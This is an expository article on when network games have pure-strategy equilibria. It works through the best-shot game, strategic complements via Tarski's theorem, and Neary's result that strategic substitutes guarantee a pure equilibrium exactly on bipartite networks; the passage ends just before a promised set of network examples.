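# Pure-strategy equilibria in network games with strategic complements and substitutes

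## Network games, pure equilibria and the two kinds of incentive

In a network game, each player's payoff depends only on its own action and the actions of its neighbours, the players it is linked to. Economists use such games to study whether people buy a product, get a vaccination or gather costly information when those around them face the same choice. Two players without a link can still affect each other through a shared neighbour, so behaviour at one end of a network may depend on payoffs at the other.

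The standard prediction for a network game is an equilibrium, which is a profile of actions, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own action alone. If no player randomises, the profile is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, or pure equilibrium for short. Some network games have many pure equilibria and some have none.

### Three players in a row

Three players are arranged in a row. Player 2 is linked to players 1 and 3, who are not linked to each other. Each player either acts (action 1) or stays idle (action 0). Acting might mean buying information that one's neighbours can then read for free. A player receives a benefit of 1 if it or at least one neighbour acts, and acting costs c, which lies between 0 and 1. Economists call this the best-shot game. The row of three is a small star network, in which one central player is linked to all the others. Galeotti, Goyal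 and colleagues (2006), in *Network Games*, analyse the game on star networks.

A best response is an action that gives a player its highest payoff, given what the others do. Here a player's best response is to act if no neighbour acts and to stay idle otherwise. A pure equilibrium is a profile in which every player's action is a best response to the others' actions. This example has eight profiles, few enough to check one by one.

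Two of the eight profiles are equilibria. In one, only player 2 acts. It earns 1 − c and would earn 0 by stopping, while the end players earn 1 each and would earn 1 − c by acting. In the other, the end players act and player 2 does not. The end players earn 1 − c each, player 2 earns 1, and any player who switched would earn less. The other six profiles are not equilibria. When nobody acts, any player gains by starting, and when all three act, any player gains by stopping. When only player 1 acts, player 3 has no acting neighbour and gains by starting. When only players 1 and 2 act, either gains by stopping. The remaining two profiles are the last two with players 1 and 3 exchanged, and they fail for the same reasons.

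### Nash's theorem and matching pennies

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many actions for each has an equilibrium if players may randomise. Each player chooses a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over its actions, and evaluates it by its expected payoff. Nash paired each profile of mixed strategies with the set of profiles that "counter" it, meaning that each player's strategy in the countering profile is a best response to the original profile. This set is convex, since any average of two best responses is itself a best response, and the pairing also meets a continuity condition. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore gives a profile that counters itself. This profile is an equilibrium because each player's strategy is a best response to it.

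The proof relies on those averages. Without randomisation, the profiles are separate points, so the theorem no longer applies and there may be no equilibrium. In matching pennies, the classic example, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. When both show heads, the second player gains by switching to tails. The first then gains by switching to tails, the second by switching back to heads, and the first by switching back to heads, which returns them to the start. All four profiles lie on this loop, so none of them is a pure equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time.

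The same payoffs can arise on networks when players have different preferences. Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026), in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, study conformists, who want to match most of their neighbours, and rebels, who want to differ from most of theirs. A conformist and a rebel linked only to each other play matching pennies.

A pure equilibrium is a stronger and more useful prediction than the equilibrium Nash's theorem guarantees, which may be mixed. Every pure equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each player puts all the probability on one action, but matching pennies has only a mixed equilibrium. An observer who knows that equilibrium expects each of the four outcomes a quarter of the time and cannot say which will come next. The players also have little reason to keep to it, because heads and tails give the same expected payoff against an opponent who mixes evenly.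 In the row of three, a player who departs from either pure equilibrium strictly loses. Pure equilibria are also resting points, as Cao and colleagues point out, because a population that reaches one stays there if players revise their actions one at a time and switch only when they gain.

A game that has a pure equilibrium may have more than one. The row of three has two, one with a total cost of c and the other with 2c. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) assumed that participants act independently and without communicating, so player 2 cannot know whether the end players are about to act or are waiting for player 2 to do so. Galeotti and colleagues regard this multiplicity, which appears in even the simplest networks, as the basic obstacle to predicting behaviour from network structure.

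### The gain from acting

Whether a pure equilibrium exists depends heavily on how a neighbour's action changes a player's reason to act. With two actions, a single number measures that reason. Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, defines it as the payoff from acting minus the payoff from staying idle:

D_i(x) = u_i(1, x) − u_i(0, x)

Here u_i is player i's payoff and x lists the actions of i's neighbours. Player i's best response is to act when D_i is positive and to stay idle when it is negative; at zero, either will do. To isolate the influence of one neighbour j, hold i's other neighbours fixed and take the difference that j makes:

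Δ_ij = D_i(j acts) − D_i(j stays idle)

Player i's payoff has increasing differences with respect to neighbour j if Δ_ij ≥ 0 whatever the other neighbours do, and decreasing differences if Δ_ij ≤ 0 whatever they do. If every player's payoff has increasing differences with respect to every neighbour, the game is one of strategic complements. If every player's payoff has decreasing differences with respect to every neighbour, it is one of strategic substitutes.

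In the row of three, D_2 equals 1 − c when both end players are idle and −c when either of them acts. When player 1 starts to act, D_2 falls by 1 if player 3 is idle and stays the same if player 3 is already acting. It never rises, and the same is true for the end players, so this is a game of strategic substitutes. Matching pennies belongs to neither class because, if a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, an opponent's switch from tails to heads raises the gain from showing heads by 2 for the player who wants to match and lowers it by 2 for the player who wants to differ.

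With more than two actions, increasing differences requires that, for every pair of actions, the gain from moving from the lower to the higher one does not shrink when neighbours' actions go up. For smooth payoffs, this is equivalent to the cross-derivative ∂²u_i/∂x_i∂x_j never being negative (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2021, *Analysis and Interventions in Large Network Games*).

The terms "strategic complements" and "strategic substitutes" come from the study of oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers. Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced them in a 1985 article. The working paper behind that article, *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983), distinguishes the two by whether more aggressive play by one firm, meaning a lower price or a higher quantity, raises or lowers its competitors' marginal profitability.

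Competition between two firms can create either kind of incentive. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same good at a market price of 10 − q_1 − q_2, where q_1 and q_2 are their quantities. Firm 1 earns q_1(10 − q_1 − q_2), so its best quantity is (10 − q_2)/2. Firm 1 cuts back by half a unit for each extra unit its rival produces, so quantities are strategic substitutes. Suppose instead that the firms sell similar but distinct goods and set prices p_1 and p_2, with firm 1 selling 10 − 2p_1 + p_2 units. Firm 1's best price is (10 + p_2)/4, which rises with its rival's price, so prices are strategic complements.

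Price competition and quantity competition can each produce either strategic complements or strategic substitutes, as noted in the 1983 abstract. Quantity competition, for instance, can produce strategic complements when demand has constant elasticity. The kind of incentive therefore has to be derived from the payoffs, although textbooks often assign it by the form of competition.

### Incentive effects and payoff effects

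In the oligopoly examples, the rival's action also changes firm 1's profit directly. A larger rival quantity lowers it, and a higher rival price raises it. This effect is separate from the effect on firm 1's incentives. The two are easy to confuse because it is natural to assume that a neighbour whose action benefits a player also encourages that player to act. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, distinguished them by calling an effect on others' payoffs a spillover (other economists say externality) and reserving complementarity for an effect on the return to a player's own action.

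All four combinations of sign can occur. The table shows a two-player game for each, with illustrative payoffs. Each arrow shows the change when the neighbour goes from idle to acting.

| Effect of the neighbour's action | Example | Payoff if the player is idle | Payoff if the player acts | Gain from acting, D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps; raises the incentive | Joining a messaging service | 0 → 0 | −½ → ½ | −½ → ½ |
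| Helps; lowers the incentive | Providing a local public good | 0 → 1 | ½ → ½ | ½ → −½ |
| Hurts; raises the incentive | Advertising to keep one's customers | 0 → −1 | −½ → −½ | −½ → ½ |
| Hurts; lowers the incentive | Entering a small market | 0 → 0 | ½ → −½ | ½ → −½ |

The public good is the best-shot game with c = ½. When the neighbour provides the good, an idle player's payoff rises from 0 to 1, so the player no longer wants to provide it. In advertising, by contrast, a rival's campaign takes customers from a firm that does not advertise. This harms the firm and makes it worthwhile to advertise in response.

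The last column takes only two forms. Since best responses depend on D_i alone, the messaging game and the advertising game have the same two pure equilibria, one in which both players act and one in which neither does, but the players rank them in opposite orders. Two users of the messaging service earn ½ each and prefer that to staying off it, while two advertisers lose ½ each and would prefer that neither advertised. Cooper and John prove more generally that, among equilibria in which everyone takes the same action, players prefer the one with the higher action when spillovers are positive and the one with the lower action when spillovers are negative.

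The direct effect on payoffs therefore affects how good an equilibrium is, but not whether one exists. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, include this effect in their general payoff function as a term that depends only on other players' actions. The term can take any form without changing best responses.

### Thresholds and one-way influence

In many two-action games, D_i depends only on how many neighbours act, not on which ones. Parise and Ozdaglar work through a coordination game in which a player who acts earns a from each neighbour who also acts, and a player who stays idle earns b from each neighbour who also stays idle. If z of a player's d neighbours act, acting earns az and staying idle earns b(d − z), so the player acts when the share z/d is at least b/(a + b). With a = 2 and b = 1, the critical share is one third, so a player with five neighbours acts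 once two of them do.

This is a threshold game, a two-action game in which a player's best response depends only on whether the number of acting neighbours passes a personal threshold. Under strategic complements, players act when the number is above their threshold, and under strategic substitutes, they act when it is below. In the best-shot game, a player does not act if at least one neighbour does.

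Cao and colleagues study a broad class of games in which each player has its own two-by-two payoff matrix, uses one action against all its neighbours and adds up the results. Each extra acting neighbour therefore changes D_i by a fixed amount, which may differ between players. If the amount is positive, the player is a coordinator and acts when enough neighbours do. If it is negative, the player is an anti-coordinator and acts when few enough do. Cao and colleagues call a player stubborn if one action is always best for it, either because the amount is zero or because no mix of neighbours' actions can cross its threshold. Conformists and rebels have thresholds at exactly half their neighbours. The class excludes games in which it matters which neighbour acts, although Neary's definitions of complements and substitutes still cover them.

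A link in a network diagram does not show who influences whom. A small software firm may have good reason to adopt the file format of a large competitor that ignores it. The large firm's choice then changes the small firm's D_i, but the small firm's choice has no effect on the large firm's incentive. Neary draws a link whenever influence runs in at least one direction, and treats Δ_ij and Δ_ji as separate quantities. Influence is reciprocal if two linked players affect each other's incentives with equal sign and strength, as two players of the same coordination game do. In matching pennies the two effects are equally strong but have opposite signs, so influence is not reciprocal. Strategic complements and strategic substitutes restrict only the sign of each effect, so a game of either kind may contain one-way influence.

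Strategic complements always guarantee a pure equilibrium, but strategic substitutes can fail to produce one when the network contains a closed loop with an odd number of links. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (2026) describes these as the two classes economists have studied most, and examines the less settled case of networks with different kinds of players. Whether a pure equilibrium is guaranteed can also depend on reciprocity and on whether players choose from a few discrete actions or a continuous range.

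## Why strategic complements guarantee a pure equilibrium

When incentives are strategic complements and each player has finitely many actions, a simple procedure finds a pure equilibrium. Every player starts at its lowest action, and all players then choose best responses at the same time. Nobody can go lower, so each player stays put or moves up. The upward moves never weaken anyone's incentive to go higher, so in each later round players again stay put or move up. Because each player has finitely many actions, the moves eventually stop, and every player is then at a best response.

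This argument requires that a player never respond to higher actions by its neighbours with a lower action of its own. With two actions, this holds because the gain from acting, D_i, does not fall when a neighbour starts to act. With more actions, a player may have several best responses, so we assume it always chooses the smallest. Suppose that a is the smallest best response to the neighbours' actions x, and that when the neighbours move up to x′, the smallest best response is some lower action b. At x, a gives a strictly higher payoff than b, since otherwise b would be a smaller best response. Under increasing differences, the gain from moving from b to a is at least as large at x′ as at x. So a also gives a strictly higher payoff than b at x′, which contradicts the assumption that b is a best response there.

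If n players have m actions each, they can make at most n(m − 1) upward moves in total, so the procedure ends within that many rounds. It ends at the least equilibrium, in which every player's action is no higher than in any other equilibrium. Let e be any equilibrium. The starting profile is no higher than e. If the profile in some round is no higher than e, each player's smallest best response to it is no higher than their smallest best response to e, which is no higher than their action in e. The profile therefore stays no higher than e in every round, including the last.

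If players start from their highest actions and repeatedly choose their largest best responses, they reach the greatest equilibrium by the same reasoning. *Games on Networks* describes both procedures.

The proof does not depend on the shape of the network. It also does not require player i's effect on player j to equal j's effect on i, so influence can be unequal or one-way.

### Two triangles

Players 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to each other, and so are players 4, 5 and 6. Players 3 and 4 are also linked. A player who acts earns the number of their neighbours who act minus 1½, and a player who stays idle earns 0, so each player acts only if at least two neighbours act.

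Nobody wants to move from the lowest profile, in which everyone is idle, so this is the least equilibrium. The highest profile, in which everyone acts, is also an equilibrium because each player has at least two acting neighbours. Two more equilibria lie in between. In one, players 1, 2 and 3 act while the others stay idle, since each of the three has two acting neighbours and player 4 has only one. The other is the mirror image, in which only players 4, 5 and 6 act.

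There are no others, because in each triangle either all three players act or none do. Player 1 acts only if players 2 and 3 both do, and player 2 acts only if players 1 and 3 both do. Player 3 needs two acting neighbours, and player 4 is only one, so player 3 acts only if player 1 or player 2 does.

Now suppose that player 1 acts whatever the others do. The game then has three equilibria: player 1 acts alone, players 1, 2 and 3 act, or everybody acts. It is not an equilibrium for only player 1 and the far triangle to act, because player 3 would then have two acting neighbours, players 1 and 4, and would also act, followed by player 2.

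Making the middle link one-way changes which equilibria exist, but there is still at least one. Suppose that player 3 still counts player 4 as a neighbour but player 4 ignores player 3, and that player 5, instead of player 1, always acts. Then there is an equilibrium in which players 1, 2, 3 and 5 act and players 4 and 6 stay idle. This would not be an equilibrium with a two-way link, because player 4 would see both player 3 and player 5 acting and would act too.

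### The general theorem

With infinitely many actions the climb may never end, so the existence proof instead uses a theorem that Tarski found in 1939 and published in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* (1955). He proved that every increasing map from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point, an element that the map sends to itself. A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The numbers from 0 to 1, endpoints included, form a complete lattice. The action profiles of a game in which each player picks such a number also form one, if one profile counts as higher than another when no player's action is lower in it.

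In a game, let f(x) be the profile of largest best responses to x. Under strategic complements, f is increasing. Let S be the set of profiles x with f(x) ≥ x, meaning that no player's largest best response is below their current action. S is nonempty because it contains the lowest profile. Let u be the least upper bound of S. For every x in S, x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u), so f(u) is also an upper bound of S and u ≤ f(u). Since f is increasing, f(u) ≤ f(f(u)), so f(u) is in S and f(u) ≤ u. Hence f(u) = u, and u is a pure equilibrium. It is also the greatest one, because every equilibrium is in S.

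Donald Topkis brought this reasoning to games in 1979. Vives (1990) used it to study the existence and order of equilibria when payoffs need not be quasiconcave. Quasiconcavity rules out a payoff with two separate peaks in a player's own action, and the usual existence proofs for continuous actions rely on it. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that a least and a greatest pure equilibrium exist under the following conditions:

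- Each player's action set is a complete lattice.
- Each player's payoff has increasing differences in its own action and the others' actions.
- If an action has several components, raising one component never lowers the gain from raising another.
- Payoffs are bounded above, are continuous in the others' actions and do not drop suddenly as a player's own action approaches a limit.

For finite games with one-dimensional actions, only increasing differences has to be checked. The other conditions hold automatically.

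### What fails without each premise

Without a highest action, players can keep raising their actions in response to each other forever. If two players each want to name a whole number one larger than the other's, no pair of numbers satisfies both. Unbounded continuous actions raise the same problem. An equilibrium can also fail to exist when the action set has a highest and a lowest action but is missing a point in between. Suppose two players choose numbers between 0 and 1, and each wants to be halfway between the other's number and ½. The only equilibrium is for both to choose ½. If ½ is removed from the action set, each player still has a best response to every remaining number, but there is no equilibrium. *A Characterization of Complete Lattices* (Davis, 1955) shows that every lattice that is not complete has an increasing map with no fixed point, so completeness is exactly what Tarski's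 theorem requires.

Matching pennies lacks increasing differences and has no pure equilibrium. The proof, however, requires less than increasing differences. The claim about best responses needs only that if a player gains by raising its action when its neighbours' actions are low, it still gains, even if by less, when their actions are higher. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, trace how later work rebuilt the theory on this weaker "single-crossing" property. Milgrom and Roberts had already noted that one patent-race model has increasing differences only after each payoff is replaced by its logarithm. This leaves every player's ranking of its actions unchanged, so the pure equilibria are the same.

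Whether a game meets the condition can also depend on how the modeller orders the actions. In Milgrom and Roberts's model of an arms race over several periods, the countries' choices are complements if a higher action means a larger stock of weapons in each period, but not if it means more spending in each period. Vives and Vravosinos point out that most games would qualify if one could choose the order after finding the equilibria, although this is of little practical use. A neighbour who has no effect on a player does not violate the condition. Vives and Vravosinos cite evidence that large Belgian manufacturers respond strongly to competitors' prices while small ones do not, and the theorem covers a market containing both.

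The condition on components matters when a player's action is a bundle of choices. Suppose player 1 can take up activity A, activity B, both or neither. A is worth 2 if player 2 acts and nothing otherwise, B is always worth 1, and doing both reduces player 1's payoff by 10. Player 2 gains 1 by acting if player 1 does B and loses 1 by acting otherwise. Neither player's activities directly lower the other's gain from any activity. But when player 2 acts, player 1 chooses A, which leads player 2 to stop. Player 1 then switches to B, and player 2 starts again. The game has no pure equilibrium because A and B each make the other less worthwhile for player 1.

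Continuity matters for two reasons. The simpler one is that without it, a player may have no best response. If a player earns x for any action x below 1 and nothing at exactly 1, it can always earn more by choosing an action closer to 1 but still below it, so there is no equilibrium even if neighbours have no influence.

Continuity in the others' actions is needed to ensure that the limit of the step-by-step climb is an equilibrium. In the halfway game with ½ restored, two players who start at 0 move to ¼, then ⅜, then 7/16, and approach ½ without reaching it. Payoffs are continuous, so the limit is an equilibrium. Suppose instead that each player wants to choose 1 as soon as the other reaches ½. The climb still approaches ½, but this is not an equilibrium because at ½ both players would jump to 1. An equilibrium still exists with both at 1, and Tarski's argument establishes this although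 the climb does not reach it. *On Strategic Complementarities In Discontinuous Games With Totally Ordered Strategies*, a 2017 article, relaxes the usual conditions on jumps and on single crossing for games in which any two of a player's actions can be ranked.

### The order among equilibria

The equilibria form a complete lattice. Tarski's theorem implies this when each player has a single best response, and later work proved it more generally. Any two equilibria therefore have a least equilibrium above both. In a finite game, one can find it by starting from the profile in which each player takes the higher of its two equilibrium actions. Nobody gains by moving down from this profile, because the actions of each player's neighbours are at least as high as in the equilibrium its own action came from. Players who gain by moving up then do so until nobody can gain that way.

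The two-triangle game needs no such climb. Combining the equilibrium in which players 1, 2 and 3 act with the one in which players 4, 5 and 6 act gives the profile in which everybody acts, which is already an equilibrium. The climb becomes necessary if we add a player 7, linked to players 1 and 6, who also acts only if two neighbours do. Each triangle acting alone is still an equilibrium, but if both act, player 7 has two acting neighbours and acts too. The least equilibrium above the two is therefore the one in which all seven act.

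If every player benefits from higher actions by others, everyone weakly prefers the greatest equilibrium to every other one. Cooper and John established this ranking for equilibria in which everyone takes the same action, and Milgrom and Roberts extended it to equilibria in which actions differ. In the two-triangle game, players 3 and 4 earn 1½ each when everybody acts and at most ½ in any other equilibrium, while the other four players earn ½ whenever their own triangle acts. If higher actions help some players and hurt others, the greatest equilibrium is best for those who benefit and worst for those who are hurt. In Milgrom and Roberts's example of a new technology, the equilibrium with the widest adoption suits users whom the old technology served badly and is the least attractive to users whom the old technology served well.

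### Changes in incentives

Suppose a subsidy raises some players' gains from higher actions and lowers nobody's. If players start from their lowest actions and repeatedly best-respond, their actions in every round are at least as high as they would have been without the subsidy. The least equilibrium therefore rises or stays the same, and so does the greatest. Milgrom and Roberts proved this for any change that strengthens incentives in this way.

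The result concerns the least and greatest equilibria, and equilibria in between can disappear. When player 1 began to act unconditionally in the two-triangle game, the least equilibrium rose from nobody acting to player 1 acting alone, the greatest stayed the same, and the equilibrium with only players 4, 5 and 6 acting vanished. Players who had been in that equilibrium would move up to the one in which everybody acts. Vives and Vravosinos report more generally that, after incentives strengthen, best responses starting from any old equilibrium lead to a new one at least as high.

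The move upwards can be large even if the change is small. Dall'Asta (2021), in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, studies a threshold game with strategic complements and gives a condition, first derived by Duncan Watts, for a single new actor to set off a cascade through a large random network:

Σ_k p_k · [k(k − 1)/⟨k⟩] · F(1/k) > 1

Here p_k is the share of players with k neighbours, ⟨k⟩ is the average number of neighbours, and F(1/k) is the probability that a player with k neighbours will act once a single neighbour does. A random link leads to a player with k neighbours with probability k·p_k/⟨k⟩, since players with more links are easier to reach. If that player starts to act, it can influence k − 1 further neighbours. The sum is the average number of new actors each actor produces, and when it exceeds 1 the process can keep growing. For instance, if everyone has three neighbours,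 a cascade needs more than half the players to be willing to follow a single neighbour.

### Cohesive groups

In the two-triangle game, one triangle can act while the other stays idle, although all six players have the same payoff rule. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, studied when behaviour that begins in a small group spreads to everyone, and his notion of cohesion explains how such differences persist. A group's cohesion is the smallest share of neighbours that any member has inside the group. In each triangle, the player on the joining link has two of its three neighbours inside and the other two players have all of theirs inside, so the triangle's cohesion is two thirds.

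Suppose every player acts when at least a share q of its neighbours act. A group can act while everyone outside it stays idle if and only if the group's cohesion is at least q and the cohesion of the players outside is at least 1 − q. The first condition keeps members acting, and the second keeps outsiders from joining. When the group is one of the two triangles, both conditions hold for q between one third and two thirds. Suppose only players 1, 2 and 3 act at first. At q = ¼, player 4 joins because a third of its neighbours act, and players 5 and 6 follow because half of theirs then do. At q = ¾, player 3 stops because only two thirds of its neighbours act, and players 1 and 2 then stop because only half of theirs do.

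Morris studied infinite populations, where the same inequalities determine how far an action can spread from a finite group. On an endless line, a player next to a stretch of acting players has half its neighbours acting, so the action spreads whenever q is below one half. In an endless branching network where everyone has three neighbours and no path loops back, a player next to a connected acting group has only a third of its neighbours acting, so the action spreads only if q is at most one third. The difference reflects what Morris calls neighbour growth, which is how fast the number of players within k links of a given player rises with k. Spreading is easiest when local interaction is sufficiently uniform and this number does not grow exponentially, as it does in the branching network.

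### How many equilibria, and which one

A chain of triangles shows how quickly the number of equilibria can grow. A single link joins each triangle to the next, no player has more than one of these links, and each player acts only if at least two neighbours do. Each triangle again acts as a whole or not at all, whatever the triangles beside it do. A chain of m triangles therefore has 2^m pure equilibria, and ten triangles, with only 30 players, have 1,024. Using methods from statistical physics that the paper describes as non-rigorous, Dall'Asta finds that in random networks, too, the number of equilibria with low or medium levels of action can grow exponentially with the number of players.

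The existence theorem does not determine which of these equilibria will occur. The climb from the bottom proves that a least equilibrium exists, but real players need not start there. The theorem does give a range, from the least equilibrium to the greatest. Milgrom and Roberts showed that every strategy that survives repeated removal of strictly dominated strategies (those that always give a lower payoff than some alternative) lies in this range. All mixed equilibria lie in it too.

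How much this rules out varies from game to game. Suppose two firms each have a best price of (10 + p)/4, where p is the rival's price. If both start at 0, they move to 2.5, 3.125 and about 3.28. If both start at 5, they move to 3.75, about 3.44 and about 3.36. Both sequences approach 10/3, so the least and greatest equilibria coincide and the prediction is exact. But in the two-triangle game, the least equilibrium is the lowest profile and the greatest is the highest, so the range excludes nothing. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that their result is of little help in such cases.

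Vives and Vravosinos cite a proof that, when the complementarity is strict, any equilibrium in which two or more players randomise is unstable under a broad class of learning processes. They give this as a reason to concentrate on pure equilibria.

### When players also choose their links

So far the network has been fixed. In *Games on Endogenous Networks*, Sadler and Golub (2022) let players choose their neighbours as well as their actions. An outcome is then a network and an action profile. It is pairwise stable if the profile is a pure equilibrium on that network, no player gains by dropping a link, and no two unlinked players could add a link that benefits at least one of them without hurting the other. Because adding a link requires both players' consent, strategic complements in actions alone no longer guarantee a stable outcome.

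Sadler and Golub prove that a stable outcome exists when three conditions hold. First, actions are strategic complements on every fixed network. Second, extra links elsewhere never reduce a player's desire for a link. Third, a player's desire for a link either rises with both its own action and the prospective neighbour's action, or falls with both.

The proof repeats the earlier argument with the network included in the profile. If higher actions make links more attractive, they lead to more links, and more links lead to higher actions. The map from one outcome to the next is therefore increasing and has a fixed point by Tarski's theorem. If higher actions make links less attractive, reversing the order of the actions again produces an increasing map.

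If the two effects have opposite signs, there may be no stable outcome. In Sadler and Golub's example, two players like having active neighbours but want links less when they are active themselves. Without a link, each prefers to act and earns 1. When both act, a link raises each payoff to 1¼, so they form one. Once linked, each prefers to be idle whatever the other does, and when both are idle each earns −¼. They would earn 0 without the link, so they drop it, and then both want to act again.

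Stable outcomes can exist even when the signs are opposite. Sadler and Golub use the same combination to model study groups at the US Air Force Academy, where hard-working friends are valuable but time spent studying makes friendships harder to keep. In a squadron with two cadets of ability 4 and three of ability 9, they find two stable outcomes. If all five study together, the weaker cadets perform at 6½ and the stronger ones at 7⅓. If the squadron splits by ability, the weaker cadets perform at 4 and the stronger ones at 9. Of these two outcomes, cadets reach only the split when they start from an empty network and add links one at a time. Sadler and Golub offer this as an explanation for why, in an experiment at the academy, squadrons designed to help weaker cadets lowered their performance.

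## Strategic substitutes and networks without odd cycles

Under strategic substitutes, repeated best responses from the lowest profile may never reach an equilibrium. In the best-shot game on the row of three, suppose everyone starts idle and all players choose best responses at the same time in each round. Nobody has an acting neighbour at first, so all three act. Everybody then has an acting neighbour, so all three stop. This cycle repeats without reaching either of the game's two pure equilibria.

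The climb works under complements because an upward move by one player never makes another want to move down, but under substitutes it can. Let f(x) be the profile of smallest best responses to x. When x rises, f(x) falls or stays the same, so Tarski's theorem does not apply to f. Applying f twice reverses the direction twice, so f(f(x)) rises or stays the same when x rises. The theorem therefore applies to f(f(x)), and some profile satisfies f(f(x)) = x. But this profile need not be an equilibrium. In the row of three, the profile in which everyone is idle satisfies the equation only because the players leave it and return every second round.

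Sometimes the process converges anyway. In the earlier example of quantity competition, each of the two firms has a best quantity of (10 − q)/2, where q is its rival's quantity. If both start at 0, they move to 5, 2.5, 3.75 and 3.125, converging to 10/3 with values alternately above and below it. With a third firm in the market, q becomes the total output of a firm's two rivals. The three firms then move from 0 to 5, back to 0 and so on, although 2.5 each is an equilibrium. *Characterizing Stability Properties in Games with Strategic Substitutes* (Roy and Sabarwal, 2012) shows that this sequence converges exactly when every adaptive process leads to the same pure equilibrium. When it doesn't converge, a pure equilibrium may still exist, but proving this takes a different argument.

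### Renaming actions

Suppose player 2, in the middle of the row of three, swaps the names of its actions, so that 1 now means staying idle and 0 means acting. The end players keep the old names. An end player wants to act when player 2 is idle, so it now chooses 1 when player 2 chooses 1. Player 2 wants to stay idle when at least one end player acts, so it now chooses 1 when at least one end player chooses 1. Every player's gain from choosing 1 now rises or stays the same when a neighbour chooses 1, so the game has become one of strategic complements, with the same payoffs as before.

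With the actions renamed, everyone chooses 0 in the least equilibrium, so player 2 acts and the end players do not. In the greatest equilibrium, everyone chooses 1, so the end players act and player 2 does not. Checking all eight profiles produced the same two equilibria.

To see why the swap works, write out the effect of neighbour j on player i's gain from acting, with i's action first and j's second:

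Δ_ij = [u_i(1, 1) − u_i(0, 1)] − [u_i(1, 0) − u_i(0, 0)]

Swapping the names of i's actions reverses the sign of each bracket. Swapping the names of j's actions exchanges the two brackets. Either change multiplies Δ_ij by −1, and making both leaves it as it was. Neary sets r_i = 1 if player i's actions are renamed and r_i = 0 if they are not, and writes the new effect as

Δ_ij(new) = (−1)^(r_i + r_j) · Δ_ij

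So renaming one player's actions reverses the sign on all of that player's links, unless the neighbour's actions are renamed too.

In a two-player game with strategic substitutes, reversing the order of one player's actions turns the substitutes into complements. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2020) uses this step to show that such games have a pure equilibrium. With more players, this step requires reversing the order for exactly one of the two players on every link in the network.

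### Neary's theorem

In a bipartite network, the players split into two groups with links only between the groups, so we can rename consistently by renaming the actions of everyone in one group. Every link then has one renamed end, so every effect changes sign and substitutes become complements. The climb finds an equilibrium of the renamed game, and restoring the old names gives an equilibrium of the original. This works even if influence is unequal or one-way, because the existence proof for complements does not require reciprocity.

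Renaming works only on bipartite networks. Every link has a nonzero effect in at least one direction, and the renaming must reverse the sign of that effect, so every link must join a renamed player to one who keeps the old names. This makes the network bipartite. On a triangle, for instance, two of the three players must be treated alike, and the effect between them keeps its sign.

Neary proves that a network is bipartite if and only if every two-action game of strategic substitutes on it has a pure equilibrium. For any network with an odd cycle, he constructs a substitutes game that has none.

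On bipartite networks, the results about the order of equilibria also carry over, although "higher" now means more action in one group and less in the other. One equilibrium has the first group acting as much as in any equilibrium and the second as little, and another has the reverse. In both, a subsidy for acting that goes only to the first group never lowers that group's actions and never raises the second group's. A subsidy to both groups has no such clear effect, because after the renaming it pushes one group up and the other down. Neary also suggests that methods for finding every equilibrium of a complements game might be applied to substitutes games on bipartite networks, since renaming leaves the number of equilibria unchanged.

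### A triangle with no pure equilibrium

Neary's construction is simplest on a triangle. Arrange players 1, 2 and 3 in a circle, so that player 1 comes before player 2, player 2 before player 3, and player 3 before player 1. Each player gains 1.5 from acting if nobody else acts. The gain falls by 2 if the player's predecessor acts and by 1 if its successor acts. Both effects are negative, so this is a game of strategic substitutes. With x_i = 1 if player i acts and 0 otherwise, the gains are

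D_1 = 1.5 − 2x_3 − x_2
D_2 = 1.5 − 2x_1 − x_3
D_3 = 1.5 − 2x_2 − x_1

None of the eight profiles is a pure equilibrium:

| Who acts | D_1 | D_2 | D_3 | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | All three, by starting |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Player 3, by starting |
| 1 and 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | Player 1, by stopping |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Player 2, by starting |
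| 2 and 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Player 3, by stopping |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Player 1, by starting |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Player 2, by stopping |
| Everybody | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | All three, by stopping |

The six middle rows form a loop. In each, exactly one player wants to switch, and that switch leads to the next row, or from the last of the six back to the first.

A shorter argument shows the same problem. Whatever its successor does, a player gains at least 0.5 from acting if its predecessor is idle and at most −0.5 if its predecessor acts. Each player therefore wants to do the opposite of its predecessor. If player 1 acts, player 2 should be idle, player 3 should act, and player 1 should then be idle.

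The same idea extends to any network with an odd cycle. A player on the cycle with d neighbours gains d − ½ from acting if none of them act. This gain falls by d if the player's predecessor on the cycle acts, and by 1 for each other neighbour who acts. The other neighbours can reduce the gain by at most d − 1 in total, so the player acts exactly when its predecessor is idle. Players off the cycle always prefer to stay idle. In an equilibrium, actions would have to alternate around the cycle, which is impossible with an odd number of players.

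This construction depends on unequal influence, not on missing influence, since all its effects are strictly negative. If each neighbour lowered a player's gain by 2, any one player acting alone would be an equilibrium of the triangle. More generally, equal effects in both directions between each pair of players give such a game a potential function, which rules out loops like the one in the table. Changing one effect is enough to create an equilibrium here. If player 2's action lowers player 1's gain by 2 instead of 1, player 1 no longer wants to start acting when only player 2 acts, so that profile becomes an equilibrium.

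### What an odd cycle permits

Neary's theorem is about all the substitutes games on a network taken together. If the network has an odd cycle, at least one of those games has no pure equilibrium, but many others may have one. The best-shot game has pure equilibria on all four of these networks, including the two with odd cycles:

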